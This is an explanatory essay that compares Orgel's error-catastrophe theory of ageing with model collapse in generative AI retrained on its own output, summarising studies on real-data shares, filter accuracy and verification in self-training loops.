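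Orgel's original 1963 equation had no stable case because each generation added errors in proportion to those already present, so any positive feedback made them grow exponentially (Harley, 1979, *Aging, Protein Synthesis, and Mistranslation in Cultured Human Cells*). His 1970 correction allowed for a steady state and noted that b might not always exceed 1. One reason is that a faulty enzyme may work slowly or not at all, and so contribute little to the next round. Cells also break down many faulty proteins.

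### Models with two stable states

The recursion treats b as constant, but the feedback should change as errors accumulate. Suppose an enzyme works properly only if 50 particular amino acids are all correct. A correct enzyme makes one mistake in every 1,000 choices. A faulty enzyme gets 90% of its choices wrong, but works at only 1% of the normal speed.

At low error rates, correct enzymes do nearly all the work. A small rise in the error rate increases the share of faulty enzymes by up to 50 times as much, but these work so slowly that b is only about 50 × 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.45. But at an error rate of 5%, only 8% of enzymes have all 50 amino acids right, and the faulty ones do enough of the work to push the error rate higher. A cell that starts with an error rate below about 2.8% therefore settles at 0.2%, and one that starts above 2.8% ends up at 90%. If faulty enzymes worked at 10% of normal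 speed, b would be about 4.5 at low error rates, and every cell would end up at 90%.

Hoffmann in 1974, and Kirkwood and Holliday in 1975, developed more detailed models of this kind. According to the summary of work on error propagation in Bedian's *The Possible Role of Assignment Catalysts* (1982), sufficiently accurate machinery can maintain correct translation, but a high starting error rate can drive it into a stable state full of errors. In Orgel's linear recursion, whether errors run away depends only on b, not on the starting error rate.

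### What experiments on ageing cells found

Many biologists tested Orgel's feedback as a full explanation of ageing, although he did not present it as one. The feedback implies that old cells should make more faulty proteins than young ones, and early results seemed to support this. In 1972 Holliday and Tarrant found that cultured human cells accumulate heat-sensitive enzymes towards the end of their lifespan, which could be a sign of faulty proteins. But Harley notes that such changes could have other explanations.

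Harley measured the errors more directly. He starved human cells of the amino acid histidine, which made them substitute the wrong amino acid often enough for him to detect, and then used a computer model to estimate the normal error rate. The estimate was about 1.1 errors per 10,000 in both young and old cells.

Selection between cells might have hidden the feedback, because error-prone cells could die or divide more slowly. Orgel thought such selection was the most likely way for a cell line to escape runaway errors. Wojtyk and Goldstein (1982), in *Clonal selection in cultured human fibroblasts*, found that vigorous cells with low error rates came to dominate mixed cultures. They then kept old cultures at maximum density for 16 weeks to minimise selection, and the error rate still did not change. They also followed 12 populations, each descended from a single cell. Error rates stayed constant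 in ten of them and jumped three- to fivefold in the other two.

A more direct test of b is to raise the error rate and see whether it keeps rising. Gallant and Palmer induced high levels of error in *E. coli* without setting off a catastrophe, which suggests that b was below 1 under those conditions.

Biologists still disagree about whether errors increase with age. *The control of translational accuracy is a determinant of healthy ageing* (2017) reports that studies using different systems and methods have repeatedly found similar error levels in old and young cells. *Error-prone translation as a driver of proteostasis collapse and neurodegeneration* (2025) maintains that errors become more frequent. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, point out that older methods could have missed errors in scarce proteins, and that test-tube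 measurements may not reflect what happens in living cells. But an increase would not by itself show that b exceeds 1, since errors also rise for a while when b is below 1.

The evidence that translation errors shorten life is better. Mice with error-prone protein synthesis age prematurely, and *Increased fidelity of protein synthesis extends lifespan* (2021) reports that greater accuracy lengthens life. Zheng and colleagues compared 235 yeast strains and found no overall correlation between error rate and lifespan. Among the longest-lived tenth, strains that made fewer errors lived longer (a correlation of −0.55), but this group contained only about two dozen strains. Stronger evidence came from replacing one gene in a standard strain, which reduced errors by about 8% and lengthened life by about 9%.

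Zheng and colleagues see these results as support for Orgel's theory, but a runaway increase in errors is not needed to explain them. As they acknowledge, the error rate could level off and still be too high for a cell to stay healthy. They also suggest that b might increase with age, in which case a cell could stay stable for most of its life and cross the threshold only near the end.

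## What happens when a model is retrained on its own output with no filter?

In the simplest self-training loop, developers retrain the model on everything it produces. No output has an advantage over any other, so in Eigen's terms σ is 1, ln σ is 0, and no error rate falls below the threshold. The important questions are then how fast the model decays and how much outside material would stop it.

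### No pull towards the truth

A language model learns by adjusting its probabilities until the training text is as likely as possible. Suppose the text comes from a model with probabilities Q, and the next model has probabilities R. On average, training then minimises

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the entropy of the old model, which the new model cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old model's, and it is zero only if they are identical. In *Large Language Models Are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) conclude that the best possible result of training on raw output is an exact copy of the old model. Neither term depends on whether the old model's output is true, so if the old model names Sydney as Australia's capital 30% of the time, a perfectly trained successor will do the same.

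Real copies are inexact, and each round trains on the previous round's mistakes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a bell curve repeatedly refitted to samples drawn from its last fit. Each round, the sample average misses the previous average by a small random amount. Nothing corrects the miss, so the expected squared distance from the true average grows by the same amount each time. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove that the curve's expected width also shrinks by a constant factor per round, more slowly with larger samples. With 100 samples per round, a one-dimensional curve loses about 0.25% of its width each time.

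### How rare items disappear

If an item makes up a fraction f of a model's output, the chance that a batch of M samples contains no copy of it is

(1 − f)^M.

An item that occurs once in a million samples has about a 90% chance of being absent from a batch of 100,000. If it is absent, a model that assigns no probability to things it has never seen will never produce it again, a permanent loss like a click of Muller's ratchet.

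Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, solves the simplest case exactly. The model consists only of the frequency of each word in the corpus, and each round replaces the whole corpus with M words drawn at those frequencies. This is the Wright–Fisher model, which population geneticists use for gene variants that neither help nor harm their carriers. A word's expected frequency stays the same from one round to the next, but random fluctuations accumulate, and a word whose count reaches zero cannot return.

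The risk depends mainly on the average number of copies of an item in a batch, f × M. The table gives the chance that an item has disappeared after a given number of rounds, calculated for large batches.

| Average copies per batch at the start | Lost after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

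Overall diversity declines much more slowly. The probability that two random draws differ falls on average by a fraction 1/M per round. A loop with 200 samples per round therefore takes 138 rounds to lose half its diversity, and a loop with a million samples takes almost 700,000. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the expected time until only one item is left is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original data. They calculate that, with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

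That makes total collapse less worrying, but not the loss of rare knowledge. The table gives the same odds for a fact that appears ten times, whether the corpus has a million tokens or a quadrillion.

Language models do more than count words, and some networks lose rare items more slowly because they assign some probability to items they have not seen. Riis also studies models that predict each word from the few words before it. In these models, longer word sequences usually disappear before individual words do. The model then falls back on shorter contexts and still writes fluently, but its prose becomes more generic. Riis demonstrates this with a small model fitted to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction.

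### The experiment that made model collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named the problem "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early model collapse, in which a model loses rare items, from late model collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

In their language experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. The researchers then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this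 for nine generations, with five independent runs.

Perplexity on real articles worsened by 20 to 28 points when retraining used none of the original data, but the damage was minor when each round included a random 10% of it. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

The experiment is less general than its fame suggests. The model was tiny even for 2024, and the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling from the model's full range. Beam search probably caused some of the lost variety, since it would discard unusual text even from an infinitely large batch. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that in the 2023 version of the paper, perplexity rose, fell again and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level,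 so the models got worse but did not keep getting worse.

### Keeping the old data

Shumailov and colleagues' main loop discarded all earlier data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with a loop that keeps everything. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, starting with a fresh model each round. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. When each round's output replaced the earlier data, the error on held-out stories kept rising, and by the eighth round the largest model was producing words such as "possibilitant". When the output was added to the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell.

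Accumulation also gives later models more training data, which might have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers ran a third version in which an entirely synthetic training set grew at the same rate. Its models still deteriorated, though more slowly. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports a similar result for medical data. Without real data, increasing the number of synthetic clinical texts and chest X-rays up to fivefold over four generations gave minimal protection.

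Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the pattern with linear regression. A model fits a linear relationship to noisy data, then generates new noisy data from its fit. The table shows the average error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Models trained so far | Each batch replaces the last | Synthetic set replaced but growing | All data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
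| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

If each round's output replaces the earlier data, every round adds the full effect of its new noise. If the output is added to the earlier data instead, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total added error stays within about 1.64 times the error added by the first round. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result beyond linear regression.

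The bound holds even as the share of real data falls towards zero, but it applies only to average error. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on photographs of faces, it slowed the deterioration but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Developers may also be unwilling to train on an ever-growing pool. If they instead train on a fixed-size sample from it, the error seems to stabilise, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof of this in 2025.

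### Is there a maximum share of synthetic data?

Bertrand and colleagues consider a loop that keeps the same real dataset throughout, adds λ synthetic items for every real one, and continues training from the previous model. They prove that the loop is stable if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

"Stable" means that a model that starts close enough to the best one its design allows will move closer to it in each round. The misfit ε is the distance between the real data and that best possible model. The first model may have a different misfit, because its training may be imperfect. α is the strength of the pull from real data, measured by how sharply the fit worsens as the model's parameters move away from their best values. L limits how much this pull can change when synthetic data replace real data. The fraction Lε/α compares the distortion that the misfit can cause with the pull that corrects it.

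If ε is zero, the condition is λ < 1/2, or fewer than one synthetic item for every two real ones. Synthetic data must then make up less than a third of the training set. If Lε/α is 0.5, that limit falls to a quarter.

The proof guarantees stability below the limit, but loops above it may also be stable. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simpler loop with unlimited data and perfect fitting, in which a fraction g of each training set is real. The gap between the model and the truth is then multiplied by 1 − g each round, so it shrinks towards zero for any g above zero. It halves each round if half the data is synthetic, and falls to a tenth after 22 rounds if 90% is.

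Bertrand and colleagues' experiments fit the view that the one-third limit comes from the proof and that training can remain stable above it. They retrained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. It remained stable at every proportion they tried, up to equal amounts of real and synthetic images. On 70,000 photographs of faces, retraining on equal amounts of real and synthetic images produced samples that looked about as good as those from retraining on real data alone. But the quality scores were stable only when λ was below 0.5, which gives the theorem's limit some support. Training on synthetic images alone failed in every case.

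Retraining can also introduce a bias of its own, and this makes the share of real data more important. Suppose each round shifts the model by an amount b in the same direction, while real data close a fraction g of the existing gap. Then

gap(t+1) = b + (1 − g)·gap(t).

This has the same form as Orgel's corrected recursion for errors in protein synthesis. The gap settles at b/g, so a loop with 10% real data ends up ten times as far from the truth as it would be after a single round. With no real data, the gap grows without limit.

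Some loops do worse than this arithmetic predicts. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, repeatedly fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures. With 90% real images in every round, the recursion predicts a final gap only 11% larger than the gap after one round, but FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, doubled within six rounds. Accumulating the data did not prevent the decline either.

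Yoon and colleagues trace most of the damage to a setting that controls how strictly the generator follows its prompt. Low values made the images blurrier each round, and high values made them oversaturated and full of repeated patterns. An intermediate value slowed both kinds of damage. A consistent bias can therefore make a closed loop fail quickly, long before chance losses would matter. The experiments used small fine-tuning datasets, so the result may not carry over to pretraining.

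### Counting real samples instead of measuring their share

Countering a bias requires a large enough share of real data, but chance losses follow a different rule. Gilestro studies a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training set exactly, so finite sampling is the only source of error. Each training set has M items, of which m are fresh real samples and the rest come from the previous model.

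His main result follows from tracing two randomly chosen items backwards through the rounds. In any one round, the chance that both are copies of the same earlier item is about 1/M. The chance that one of them is a fresh real sample is about 2m/M. If they turn out to be copies of the same item, they are identical. If one of them reaches a real sample first, they are as likely to differ as two independent real samples. The second outcome is 2m times as likely as the first, so the loop keeps a fraction

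2m/(2m + 1)

of the original diversity. M cancels out because a larger training set makes both events rarer in the same proportion. That is why, while real samples are a minority, one per round keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95%, whether the training set has two hundred items or two million.

Gilestro simulated 100 independent loops with 1,000 kinds of item, and the exact version of the formula matched the results to within 0.5%. Because the curve is smooth, anyone who quotes a minimum of ten samples, or 5% of a training set of 200, has chosen to accept losing 5% of the diversity.

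Rare items require far more real samples. An item with frequency f has a probability of about 1 − e^(−mf) of appearing among m real samples. The table uses an item that occurs once per ten thousand real samples on average.

| Real samples per round | Diversity kept | Chance that the rare item is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
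| 46,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Gilestro's rule is that keeping an item of frequency f takes at least about 1/f real samples per round. More may be needed, because with 1/f samples the item is still missing from 37% of the real batches, and a single copy can disappear in the next round of sampling. Unlike in a closed loop, though, later real data can reintroduce a lost item.

Developers can get by with less real data if they choose which data to add. When Gilestro divided the 1,000 items into ten topics and used all the real data on one of them, the loop kept about half of that topic's rare items. When he spread the same amount over all ten, it kept 7%. So real data about cookery would do little to preserve a model's knowledge of tax law.

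Gilestro also tested the theory on an image generator trained on 30 kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some of which were rare. He trained each new copy of the network on the previous copy's images, and within 15 generations a separate classifier could find only one kind. When about 10% of the images in each round were real, all 30 kinds remained. This was roughly twice the share of real data that kept 95% of the diversity in his simulation, and he attributes the difference to the generator's tendency to favour its most common images.

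The digit test shows that real data prevent collapse, but not that their number matters more than their share. In one of Gilestro's text-like generators, accuracy kept improving as the share of real data rose, whereas diversity in the exact model levelled off after a few percent. A network with a bias as well as chance losses would produce this pattern. He cites other evidence for the counting rule, including a finding that about 250 documents can implant a rare behaviour in models of very different sizes, even though the larger models train on 20 times as much data. But that experiment studied how models acquire a behaviour, not whether they keep it over repeated retraining. Ten real examples in a training set of two million are unlikely to be enough for an actual language model.

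In Zenil and colleagues' idealised loop, the share of real data can fall towards zero and the model will still converge on the truth, provided that the shares sum to infinity over time. A share that falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets this condition. If the share falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original gap between the model and the truth remains permanently. With finite samples, their proof also requires the number of real samples per round to keep growing. A constant number leaves a permanent shortfall, which in Gilestro's model is a fraction 1/(2m + 1) of the original diversity.

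### Why published limits disagree

Other estimates of how much of a loop's data must be real range from almost none to almost all. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a proof that any fixed share of real data keeps the model within a bounded distance of the truth. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares are not enough, and that loops need more human data than earlier work implied. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes that later models stay close to the first only if there is exponentially less synthetic data than real data.

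Much of this disagreement comes from different standards of success. A bounded distance from the first model can still be large. Under the recursion above, 1% real data would hold the gap at a hundred times the error of one round. A stricter standard is that the model stays close to the first one, and an even stricter standard is that it keeps improving as its dataset grows. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop this improvement. A model that stops improving can still be useful, though. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that performance stayed within 3% of the baseline with up to 20% unfiltered synthetic data, and that larger models tolerated about twice the share that smaller ones did.

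Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and researchers can disagree about the same graph. In one experiment they describe, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence against collapse because the increase had stopped. Schaeffer and colleagues predict that average performance will not fall catastrophically in realistic pretraining, but that models will lose some rare material. They do not know how much will be lost or how fast.

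All these limits rest on the assumption that only real data can correct the model. Zenil and colleagues argue that anything able to prove the model wrong can also correct it, including a laboratory measurement or a program that checks mathematical proofs. A chess program can generate every game it trains on and still improve, because the rules of chess determine who won.

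## How good must a filter be for retraining on selected output to help?

The rules of chess never get the winner wrong, but most filters make mistakes. How many can a round of retraining absorb?

For a two-label classifier retrained on unlimited filtered data, Feng and colleagues have an exact answer. The tipping point between perfect accuracy and complete failure is an error rate before filtering, e, of

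1 / (1 + FPR/TPR).

### Right labels must outnumber wrong ones

The formula amounts to a majority rule. Before filtering, a share 1 − e of the labels is right, and the filter accepts a fraction TPR of those. It also accepts a fraction FPR of the wrong ones. The accepted batch therefore holds more right labels than wrong ones if

(1 − e)·TPR > e·FPR,

and solving this for e gives the limit above. In terms of the selection ratio s, which is TPR divided by FPR, the limit is s/(s + 1).

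Published error rates for working filters are rare, but *VisionFoundry* (2026) reports them for a pipeline that generates images for training vision-language models and uses an AI model to check every candidate. Human auditors found that the checker had accepted 3.2% of the wrong candidates and rejected 9.2% of the right ones.

| Filter | TPR | FPR | Selection ratio (s) | Limit on the error rate |
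|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Moderate | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| *VisionFoundry*'s checker | 90.8% | 3.2% | 28 | 97% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | unlimited | 100% |

The audit figures imply that about 22% of the candidate images were wrong before filtering and 1% afterwards, so the pipeline was far from its limit.

A bare majority is enough in the theorem because the classifier can only learn a simple rule, a straight boundary between the two classes. The wrong labels are scattered at random, so with unlimited data they cancel out, and the classifier finds the boundary that agrees with most of the labels. If most of them are wrong, it finds the same boundary with the labels swapped. ("Perfectly accurate" here means matching the best possible classifier, which was itself right about 94% of the time in Feng and colleagues' simulations, because the two classes overlap.)

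The proof assumes that the two classes are equally common, that errors are independent, and that the filter judges each example separately and treats both classes alike. It covers a single round of retraining with no real data. Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. If a model makes a systematic error on one kind of question, it will get most of those questions wrong, and a filter with the same error will accept the answers. Most answers on that topic could then be wrong even if few are wrong in the batch as a whole.

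Finite data also make the jump less sharp. In the simulations, the classifier trained with one of the weaker filters did best with about 10,000 examples and got worse with more. Extra data reduce random noise, but they probably also make the classifier reproduce the filter's mistakes more closely.

A more basic difference is that this classifier always outputs the label that wins the vote, whereas a language model that samples its answers roughly reproduces the mix it trained on. In the earlier example, a filter raised the share of right labels from 20% to 43%, and the two-label classifier still failed. A model that copied those proportions exactly would more than double its accuracy. Any selection ratio above 1 would improve such a model, and if the copying is imperfect, the filter only has to offset the accuracy lost in copying.

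### An experiment with many ways to be wrong

Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment shows roughly how large that loss can be. The network that generated the data was trained on 200,000 solved matrices, and its single answers were correct about a fifth of the time at a tolerance of 1%.

For the retraining test, the researchers took the network's single answer to each new matrix. Their filter accepted every correct answer and a chosen percentage of the wrong ones. They measured the filter's quality by the theorem's limit, which ranges from 0.5 for no filter to 1 for a perfect one. They then trained new networks from scratch on up to ten million accepted answers.

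A network trained on ten million unfiltered answers was worse than the original, although it had seen 50 times as much data. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new network overtook the original at a filter quality of about 0.65, where the filter accepts 54% of the wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the original network's error rate, as the theorem would predict, but that rate was about 80%, so the match is loose. At the break-even point, only about 32% of the accepted answers were right, so the new network matched the old one despite being trained on mostly wrong answers. This makes sense if the wrong answers differ from one another. There are many ways to get five eigenvalues wrong, so no single wrong answer would come up often enough to outweigh the right one.

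The break-even point also shows roughly how much more accurate the training data must be because the model copies it imperfectly. A perfect copier would have broken even on an unfiltered batch that was 20% correct, but the actual model needed a batch that was 32% correct.

How good the filter must be depends on which model is trained on its output. In a separate test with a looser tolerance of 2%, the original network was right about 66% of the time. The researchers selected a million of its answers by rejection sampling, which discards answers that fail a check. A network trained from scratch on these answers reached 72.1%, but the original network fell to 61.8% when fine-tuned on them. Selecting the best of 50 candidates raised the new network to 84.0% and the original to 74.1%.

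### Does anything special happen at 50%?

Filters are often hard to compare because a stricter one also leaves less data. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing only the filter and keeping the amount of data and the training method fixed.

In their first task, the model had to write a complete small video game from a one-paragraph brief. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 111 reference games. On types of game it had not trained on, 8.8% of its attempts launched without errors. They then had it write new games, kept those that launched without errors, and retrained the model on these and the reference games. After three rounds of this, 42.2% of its attempts at the untrained types launched without errors.

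To isolate the filter's effect, they repeated the first round with a lenient check that only opened and closed the project. This check accepted 887 of 888 candidates, of which 73 launched cleanly. Both versions of the round added 67 games to the training set, but 54 of the 67 from the lenient check were broken. Retraining with the strict filter raised the launch rate from 8.8% to 13.6%, while retraining with the lenient one left it almost unchanged at 8.6%.

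A second experiment varied the share of correct examples in steps. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, could solve 20.4% of a set of programming problems it had not trained on. The researchers retrained it on 1,300 of its own programs and a fixed set of reference solutions, replacing some of the correct programs with incorrect ones.

| Share of the 1,300 programs that were right | Gain in problems solved (percentage points) |
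|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs. There is no threshold at 50%, and the model still improved when only a quarter of the programs were correct. If the same rule held for the video games, the lenient filter would produce a gain of about 0.9 points, which the researchers could not have distinguished from zero with only 25 test tasks.

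These results count against a universal majority rule, but they don't show that a self-training loop is safe on mostly wrong data. The reference solutions stayed in every training set and would have limited any collapse. Each model also restarted from an earlier checkpoint, so damage could not build up over many rounds.

Single-attempt accuracy can also fail to show some of the harm. After training only on incorrect programs with valid syntax, the model still solved about 20% of problems on a single attempt, but the share it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 41.5% to 38.3%.

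### When a filter is too strict

Accepting a wrong program and rejecting a right one had very different costs. Zhou and colleagues discarded three quarters of the right programs for each problem, refilled the training set with other right ones, and found no measurable effect. Replacing a quarter of the training set with wrong programs cost 1.6 percentage points. This agrees with the arithmetic of the selection ratio, since a filter that rejects more of everything leaves the purity of the batch unchanged. (It does not hold in reinforcement learning, where a rejected right answer counts against the model.)

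A stricter filter leaves less training data unless more is generated to replace what it rejects. The strict launch test accepted about one game in twelve, so each accepted game took about twelve attempts. A strict filter can also remove hard problems entirely by rejecting every right answer to them. Zhou and colleagues cite Gureja and colleagues' work on model-written tests, which recovered useful training data by no longer requiring programs to pass every test.

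But a developer can't make up for a poor filter by generating more output. When Zhou and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, the extra attempts produced a gain of 1.6 points with the strict filter and no measurable gain with a filter that accepted programs passing only some of the tests.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) derives the effect of the filter's strictness for linear regression. The model starts with some error because it has learned from limited real examples. It answers new questions by adding random noise to its predictions, and the filter accepts an answer if it lies within a set tolerance of the truth. The model then refits itself to the accepted answers.

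If the tolerance is small compared with the noise, and enough answers pass, the squared error inherited from the first model shrinks in proportion to

(tolerance / noise)⁴.

Halving the tolerance cuts this part of the error by a factor of about 16. The noise helps because it sometimes cancels the model's mistake, and the filter selects those cases. With too little noise, only answers to questions the model already gets right pass the filter, and the model learns almost nothing from them. For language models, the equivalent would be to sample varied answers before filtering. But Feng and colleagues' network nearly doubled its accuracy by training on single, unvaried answers, so the linear result does not fully carry over to neural networks.

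Tightening the tolerance can also make the model worse. When retraining refits only some of the model's parameters, as many parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods do, the error first falls and then rises as the tolerance tightens. It rises because fewer answers pass, and errors in the frozen parameters do more damage when there are fewer answers to average over.

Sheen and Zhou checked this on human ratings of how similar two sentences are. They drew 32,000 synthetic ratings, and an intermediate tolerance gave the lowest error whether they refitted all the parameters or half of them. When they compared settings with 3,048 accepted ratings each, a tight tolerance did best. Strict filtering therefore seems to have done harm in this test mostly by discarding data, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found with programs. However, noise in the human ratings may have penalised the tightest settings.

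Sheen and Zhou prove that, with a strict enough filter that uses the exact truth, the inherited error shrinks by a constant factor in each further round, down to a floor that depends on how many answers the model generates per round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses filters that use a biased estimate of the truth, and this bias matters more the longer the loop runs.

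### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The filter's true and false positive rates depend on what counts as a correct output. For example, a solution to a math problem can reach the correct answer through two mistakes that cancel out. A filter that checks only the final answer will accept this solution, and the next model will train on both mistakes.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, measured how much the choice of filter matters over five rounds. The model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The strictest filter required a correct answer, recomputed each solution's arithmetic with an algebra program, and checked for quantities that changed without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people. About a third of the solutions with correct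 answers failed these checks.

| Filter | Solutions accepted in round 1 | GSM8K after five rounds (start: 80.5%) | MATH-500 after five rounds (start: 45.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random solution per problem) | 12.5% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Correct answer | 78% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Majority answer | 80% | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Correct answer and checked reasoning | 52% | 91.0% | 51.2% |

MATH-500 is a set of harder problems not used in training, so the last column shows how far the effects carried over to other problems.

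The unfiltered loop improved in its first round, to 82.1% on GSM8K and 46.8% on MATH-500, but by the third round it had fallen below its starting point on both. Stopping after one round would have made a filter look unnecessary. The answer-only loop peaked in the third round on GSM8K and then slipped slightly, while the loop with checked reasoning was still improving in the fifth.

Diversity fell in all the loops. Zhang measured how much the model's solutions to the same problem overlapped in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap doubled from 0.32 to 0.64 without a filter, but rose only from 0.30 to 0.35 when the filter checked the reasoning.

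The exact figures are uncertain. The unfiltered loop trained on far fewer solutions than the others, which may have contributed to its decline. Zhang also limited test answers to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model built to reason at length, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within that limit. Oddly, majority voting, which has no access to the correct answers, did better on MATH-500 than the filter that uses them. Still, the gap between checked reasoning and no filter is almost 18 points on GSM8K, while repeated evaluations differed by only one or two points.

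### Why a stronger model can be a worse filter

The best model available can fail as a filter, even though it is the obvious choice when no program can check the output. Feng and colleagues found such a case in news summarisation. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a large collection of news articles with professionally written summaries, and had it summarise the articles in the whole training set. They then retrained Llama-2 on the summaries that each of several filters selected.

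One filter was Llama-3, a newer model fine-tuned on the full collection, which wrote better summaries than Llama-2. It kept the Llama-2 summaries to which it gave the highest probability. Retraining on these worked about as well as retraining on a random selection. When Llama-2 selected from its own summaries in the same way, the retrained model was better than the original.

A filter must be able to tell its generator's good outputs from its bad ones, which is a different skill from writing well. In Feng and colleagues' theory, TPR and FPR depend both on how accurate the filter is and on how its errors line up with the generator's. They suggest that Llama-3's judgements were less closely related to the quality of Llama-2's text than Llama-2's own judgements were, and that Llama-2 favoured summaries that were easy to learn from.

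Llama-2's success is weaker evidence for self-selection than it looks, because the model chose from eight times as many articles as it had trained on, and the new articles added outside information. In the eigenvalue experiment, the network could only choose among its own answers to a given matrix, and self-selection brought no improvement.

The best filter compared each summary with the professional one and kept those that shared the most words with it. Retraining on the top eighth beat training on all the professional summaries. But the researchers scored the final models by the same kind of word overlap, which favours this filter.

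For each filter, they also calculated the theorem's limit from the measured acceptance rates, using a version of the theorem adapted to graded scores. Filters with a higher limit produced better models, and Llama-3 scored poorly. A developer with a modest number of human-checked outputs could make the same calculation before paying for training.

### How little outside help is enough?

A filter can only choose among the outputs a model produces. If the model never solves a problem, even a perfect filter has nothing to accept, and the problem drops out of the training data. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) asked how much outside help would fix this.

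In this procedure, the model makes several attempts at every problem, and a perfect checker keeps the correct ones. Problems with no correct attempt go to an outside source, such as human annotators, and its answers enter the training data unchecked. Only a fraction β of these answers has to be correct. The model then retrains on everything collected so far and tries again.

Any β above zero is enough for the model to approach perfect accuracy on these problems. Each round, the outside source correctly answers at least a fraction β of the remaining problems. The next model has some chance of reproducing those answers, and the check can pick them out, so the unsolved share shrinks to at most 1 − β of its previous size each round. By their formula, reaching 99% accuracy takes at most about 74 rounds if 10% of the outside answers are right, and about 731 if 1% are.

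Amin and colleagues compare this to boosting, a method that builds an accurate classifier from many poor ones by concentrating on the examples they got wrong. The theorem only requires the quality of the outside data to be above zero, but its other requirements are severe. The check must never make a mistake, and the model must fit its training data exactly. The outside source must also keep getting a fraction β right as the easy problems run out. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people who can answer the easiest tenth of a set would probably do much worse on the rest. They argue that annotators could keep up by correcting the improving model's near misses.

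They tested the procedure on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, over five rounds.

| Training data | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9% |
| Model's own output, unfiltered | 15.3% |
| Model's own output, right answers only | 37.1% |
| Right answers plus outside answers to failed problems | 44.6% |
| The same, with half of the outside answers wrong | 43.8% |

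Filtering alone did as well as training on human solutions, and adding the outside answers raised the score by about seven points. Making half of those answers wrong lowered the score by less than one point, which is further evidence that some wrong answers do little harm when mixed with many right ones.

The "outside source" was less independent than the name suggests, because it was the original Gemma model making extra attempts at the failed problems, with an answer key to identify the correct ones. Part of the benefit may have come from the extra attempts themselves, since accuracy still reached 42.0% when the researchers had the model make them on randomly chosen problems instead of failed ones.

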